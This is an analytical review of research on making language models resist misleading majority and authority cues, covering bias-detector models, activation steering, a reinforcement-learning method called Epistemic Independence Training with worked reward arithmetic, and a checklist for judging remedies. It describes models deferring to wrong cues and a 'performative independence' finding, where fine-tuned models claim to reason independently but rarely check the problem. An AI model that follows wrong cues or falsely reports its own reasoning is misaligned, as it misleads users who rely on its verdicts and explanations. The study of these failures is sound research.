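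Warnings are less dependable in other tests. In 2026, Wang and colleagues gave similar instructions to two Qwen3 models. When the majority cue was wrong, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 75.4% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but fell from 70.1% to 64.9% in the 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy also fell by 10 points when the cue was right. In Huang and colleagues' tests, instructions against bias greatly reduced the preference for whichever option came first but slightly worsened biases of judgement, such as anchoring.

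### A second model that checks the verdict

A warning relies on the judge to find its own mistakes. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a separate reasoning model, called a bias detector. It reads the question, the options and the judge's verdict, then writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased. If it finds no bias, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge reads the analysis and decides again, and the process repeats until the detector finds no bias or reaches a maximum number of rounds. Because the detector needs only the judge's input and output, it also works when the judge is a commercial model.

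To obtain training data, the researchers altered comparison questions to trigger one of four biases. For the majority cue, they added a claim that 90% of people preferred the worse response. They counted a verdict as biased if the judge got the original question right and the altered one wrong. A larger reasoning model then explained each case, and the researchers kept only the explanations whose conclusions matched this label. They used 1,670 such explanations to train detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

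With the 8-billion-parameter detector, the average accuracy of eight judges under the wrong majority cue rose from 54.8% to 64.6%. The paper's headline gain of 18.5 points is larger because it includes a test of bias towards long answers, where accuracy rose by 37.2 points. In that test, the correct response was a bare number and the wrong one was a long calculation by a weak model.

The 9.9-point gain under the majority cue overstates how much bias the detector removed. Yang and colleagues report that the share of pairs a judge got right both with and without the cue rose by only 4.1 points. The other 5.8 points came from pairs that the judges had got wrong even without the cue. By the researchers' definition, the cue had biased 12.5% of verdicts, so the detector offset about a third of that bias.

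The majority always preferred the worse response, so changing any verdict that agreed with it produced the right answer. This probably explains the extra corrections. A detector that flagged every agreement with a majority would do well on this test but badly in ordinary use.

The researchers checked for this by building a set in which the majority was always right. A simpler detector, trained only to label verdicts as biased or unbiased, misclassified most of these cases, while the one trained on explanations did much better. This is good evidence that the second detector learned something from the explanations beyond "the majority is wrong". The evidence covers only the detector's labels, though, and a user also needs to know whether the judge's final verdicts stay correct.

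The written analysis also helped when GPT-4o used the detector's output. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.6% with only the label, and to 59.0% with the full analysis. Since the analysis compares the merits of the two responses, the detector may be acting partly as a second judge. A useful control would give GPT-4o another model's comparison that didn't mention bias.

On two outside benchmarks with majority cues, the 8-billion-parameter detector added about 2 points of accuracy, and the 14-billion-parameter one added 7 and 5 points. With GPT-4o as the judge, running the detector took an average of 1.5 seconds and cost about $0.0024 per example. That cost is small for a single verdict but could add up in a large evaluation, which might involve millions.

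If the model's internals are accessible, another option is to remove an activation direction, but the effect needs to be compared with a control. Huang and colleagues reduced bias scores by 26% to 32% by subtracting directions associated with bias, but subtracting random directions worked almost as well. For Qwen2.5-72B, the setting that reduced judgement biases also lowered performance on other benchmarks by 19 points.

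### Training on cues that carry no information

Epistemic Independence Training, a four-step method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2026, changes the model itself through reinforcement learning. The model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method is based on the idea that a model will learn to use a cue if the cue helps predict which answer earns a reward.

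1. Take two-option questions from MMLU-Pro and add a majority cue to each. Half the cues support the correct answer and half the wrong one.
2. Have the model write eight responses to each prompt.
3. Score each response. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a readable answer with a chain of thought earns another 0.1. An independence term then adds or subtracts points depending on the cue.
4. Compare each score with the average for the same prompt, and adjust the model to make the better responses more likely.

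If the cue is wrong, the independence term adds 0.5 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.5 for following the cue. If the cue is correct, the term subtracts 0.3 for a wrong answer and adds nothing for a correct one, so that agreeing with the majority never earns a bonus.

The comparison in the fourth step gives each response an advantage:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

*R* is a response's score and *G* is the number of responses, here eight. Suppose the cue is wrong, six responses are correct and two follow the cue. Without the format reward, the six correct responses score 1.5 each and the other two score -0.5 each, for an average of 1. The correct responses have an advantage of +0.5 and the others -1.5, so training makes correct responses more likely and cue-following ones less likely. If all eight had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn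 nothing from the question. Training also penalises drifting too far from the model's original behaviour.

The incentives are easier to see with the bonus and both penalties set to 1.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cue is wrong | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 - 1 = -1 |
| Cue is correct | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 - 1 = -1 |

A model that ignores the cue and is right 80% of the time gets an average reward of 0.8 × 2 - 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 when the cue is wrong and 0.8 × 1 - 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 when it is correct. If the cue is wrong half the time, the model's expected reward is 1.0. A model that always follows the cue gets -1 when the cue is wrong and 1 when it is correct, for an average of 0. A model that always chooses the other option gets 2 and -1, for an average of 0.5. Independent reasoning therefore has the highest expected reward of the three strategies.

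If every cue were wrong, rejecting the cue would earn 2 each time, compared with 1.4 for reasoning, so the model would learn to oppose majorities. Wang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B only on wrong cues. When the majority was wrong, the share of answers that matched the clean-prompt answer rose from 63.6% to 84.2%. When the majority was right, that share fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

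Even with balanced cues, the reward isn't completely neutral. Suppose the model thinks the majority's option has a probability *p* of being correct. The expected reward is 2*p* - 1 for agreeing and 2 - 3*p* for disagreeing, so agreeing is better only if *p* is above 0.6. With the weights the researchers used, the threshold is about 0.61. A model that is only 55% sure the majority is right therefore does better by choosing the other option. The claim that using the cue can't increase the expected reward is true of the points for accuracy, but not of the full reward.

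That tilt may partly explain why the method works. When the researchers removed the independence term, the share of unchanged answers under a wrong majority fell from 80.0% to 65.8%, close to its level before training. Rewarding accuracy alone also produced almost no improvement, although the cues were still balanced. Making a cue uninformative doesn't seem to be enough, at least in a short training run, and the model also has to be penalized for following it.

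### What the training changed

The researchers trained models on mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, and tested them on 432 questions from biology, computer science, economics and health. They compared the method with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce written examples of correct reasoning on prompts with majority cues. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy.

| Prompt | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Independence training |
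|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.0% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| Correct majority cue | 83.8% | 85.2% | 91.9% |
| Wrong majority cue | 70.1% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| Correct authority cue | 82.5% | 85.9% | 87.9% |
| Wrong authority cue | 73.1% | 74.2% | 75.6% |

Independence training raised accuracy under a wrong majority cue by 13.2 points, above that of the untrained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. More than half of this gain reflects better accuracy without the cue, which rose by 7.4 points. The rest reflects greater resistance to the cue, which lowered accuracy by 6.9 points before training and 1.1 points after. The model also did better when the majority was right, so it hadn't simply learned to oppose majorities.

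The training transferred less well to authority cues, which it did not include. Accuracy with a wrong authority cue rose by 2.5 points, but accuracy without the cue rose by more, so the drop caused by the cue grew from 3.9 points to 8.8. The earlier problems with the figures for the untrained model make this comparison uncertain. The drop shrank from 33 points to 26 on MedQA and from 53.5 to 42 on HellaSwag, so an expert's wrong opinion still greatly reduced accuracy on both.

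The training did not reduce the model's preference for the first option. After training, the model got 90.4% right when the correct answer came first and 40.9% when it came second, compared with 93.2% and 47.7% before. Learning to discount other people's opinions would not necessarily weaken a preference based on answer order.

The largest reported improvement is also the least reliable. With a distractor supporting the wrong answer, accuracy rose 39.1 points, from 45.9% to 85.0%. But the untrained model's distraction figures are almost identical for the validation and test questions, probably because of a copying error, and its starting score is far below the 70.8% reported for the smaller Qwen3 model. The corresponding gains on MedQA and HellaSwag were only 1.5 and 4 points.

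Supervised fine-tuning cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on clean prompts from 84.3% to 52.1%, about the level of guessing. This suggests that training damaged the model generally, so the result is poor evidence about whether examples can teach resistance to cues. On the 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning came within 3 points of independence training under a wrong majority cue, a difference that could be chance. However, the fine-tuned model gave the same answer with and without the wrong cue on 68.8% of questions, compared with 80.0% after independence training.

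Two other training methods also came close. Both train a model to perform equally well across different conditions, in this case prompts with and without cues. One of them, invariant risk minimisation, reached 80.3% under a wrong majority cue and 78.3% under a wrong authority cue, where it beat independence training by 2.7 points.

The results for other models were mixed. In Qwen3-8B, the drop caused by a wrong majority shrank only from 7.1 to 5.2 points. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 25.4% to 38.7% under the same kind of cue, which is still worse than guessing between two options. Wang and colleagues didn't test models with 70 billion parameters or more.

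### Claims of independence and actual checking

To see how training had changed the models' reasoning, the researchers sampled chains of thought from each version and counted four features.

| Feature of the chain of thought | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Independence training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses relevant subject knowledge | 34% | 12% | 87% |
| Includes a calculation or logical check | 45% | 12% | 91% |
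| Gives reasons for rejecting a conflicting cue | 8% | 5% | 78% |
| States that it is thinking independently | 15% | 89% | 72% |

The fine-tuned model usually wrote that it wouldn't let others influence it, but rarely worked on the problem. Wang and colleagues call this "performative independence". They suggest that imitation rewards a model for copying the wording of its examples, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching the right answer. They acknowledge that the two methods differ in several other ways, so this explanation is tentative.

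Independence training produced some sound reasoning. In the divisibility problem that the untrained model got wrong, 3*x* + 7*y* is divisible by 11, and the model has to choose another expression that must also be. The trained model worked out that *x* has the same remainder as 5*y* when divided by 11, substituted this into 4*x* - 9*y*, and got 11*y*. That confirmed B, which was also the majority's answer.

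But the trained model's reasons can be bad even when its answer is right. In the question about clocks on a fast spaceship, it rejected the recommended answer, the moon, partly because the moon is farther away. Distance is irrelevant, but the paper counts this as a success because the answer matches the key.

The counts probably come mostly from prompts with wrong cues, since a model can have good reasons to reject a cue in 78% of cases only if most of the cues are wrong. Counting features such as "relevant knowledge" also requires judgement, so the counts would be more convincing if the people counting didn't know which model had written each chain.

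### True expert claims

A model trained to resist cues might start to reject good advice. Wang and colleagues checked for this by adding expert claims that supported the correct answer. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 77.3% to 84.7% and the trained model's rose from 76.7% to 89.3%, so training had not made the model dismiss experts.

The researchers interpret the larger benefit, 12.7 points instead of 7.3, as a sign that the model had learned to verify claims. It could equally mean that the model deferred more to experts. A model that verified everything would gain little from being told the answer, and the researchers define epistemic independence as giving the same answers regardless of the cue. On the main test, the gap between accuracy with correct and wrong authority cues also widened, from 9.4 to 12.3 points, which fits more deference better than more independence.

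The differences may be too small to support either reading. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of 150 questions. If that was the sample size, the trained model answered seven more questions correctly than the untrained model when the expert claim was true. Its clean accuracy was no higher than the untrained model's on this test, although it had been 7 points higher on the main test.

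### A checklist for judging a remedy

Studies most often report accuracy under wrong cues, which can rise for different reasons. Suppose a model answers 80% of two-option questions correctly without a cue and follows the cue on a random fifth of questions. The table shows what its accuracy would be after four possible changes.

| After the remedy, the model | Clean | Correct cue | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
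| Behaves as before | 80% | 84% | 64% |
| Ignores the cue | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always opposes the cue | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Knows more, but follows the cue as often | 90% | 92% | 72% |

The models in the last two rows both improve on 64%, but neither has learned to weigh a cue sensibly. Four checks help distinguish these cases.

1. Clean accuracy: run the remedy on clean prompts too, and calculate the accuracy drop from that score. If clean accuracy rises as much as accuracy under the wrong cue, the remedy has improved the model's answers without making it more resistant.
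2. Correct cues: include as many correct cues as wrong ones and report them separately. A large loss under correct cues means that the model has learned to oppose them. If the prompt states that a source is usually right, a good remedy should still let the model use it when unsure.
3. Unseen cues: test sources, wordings and positions that didn't appear in the remedy's examples or training data. A remedy for majority claims should also face expert claims, irrelevant remarks and a changed order of options, with a separate result for each.
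4. Unseen tasks: try other subjects, more than two options, and free answers. For an LLM judge, this should include real pairs of responses as well as exam questions, since a model may resist a majority on one and follow it on the other.
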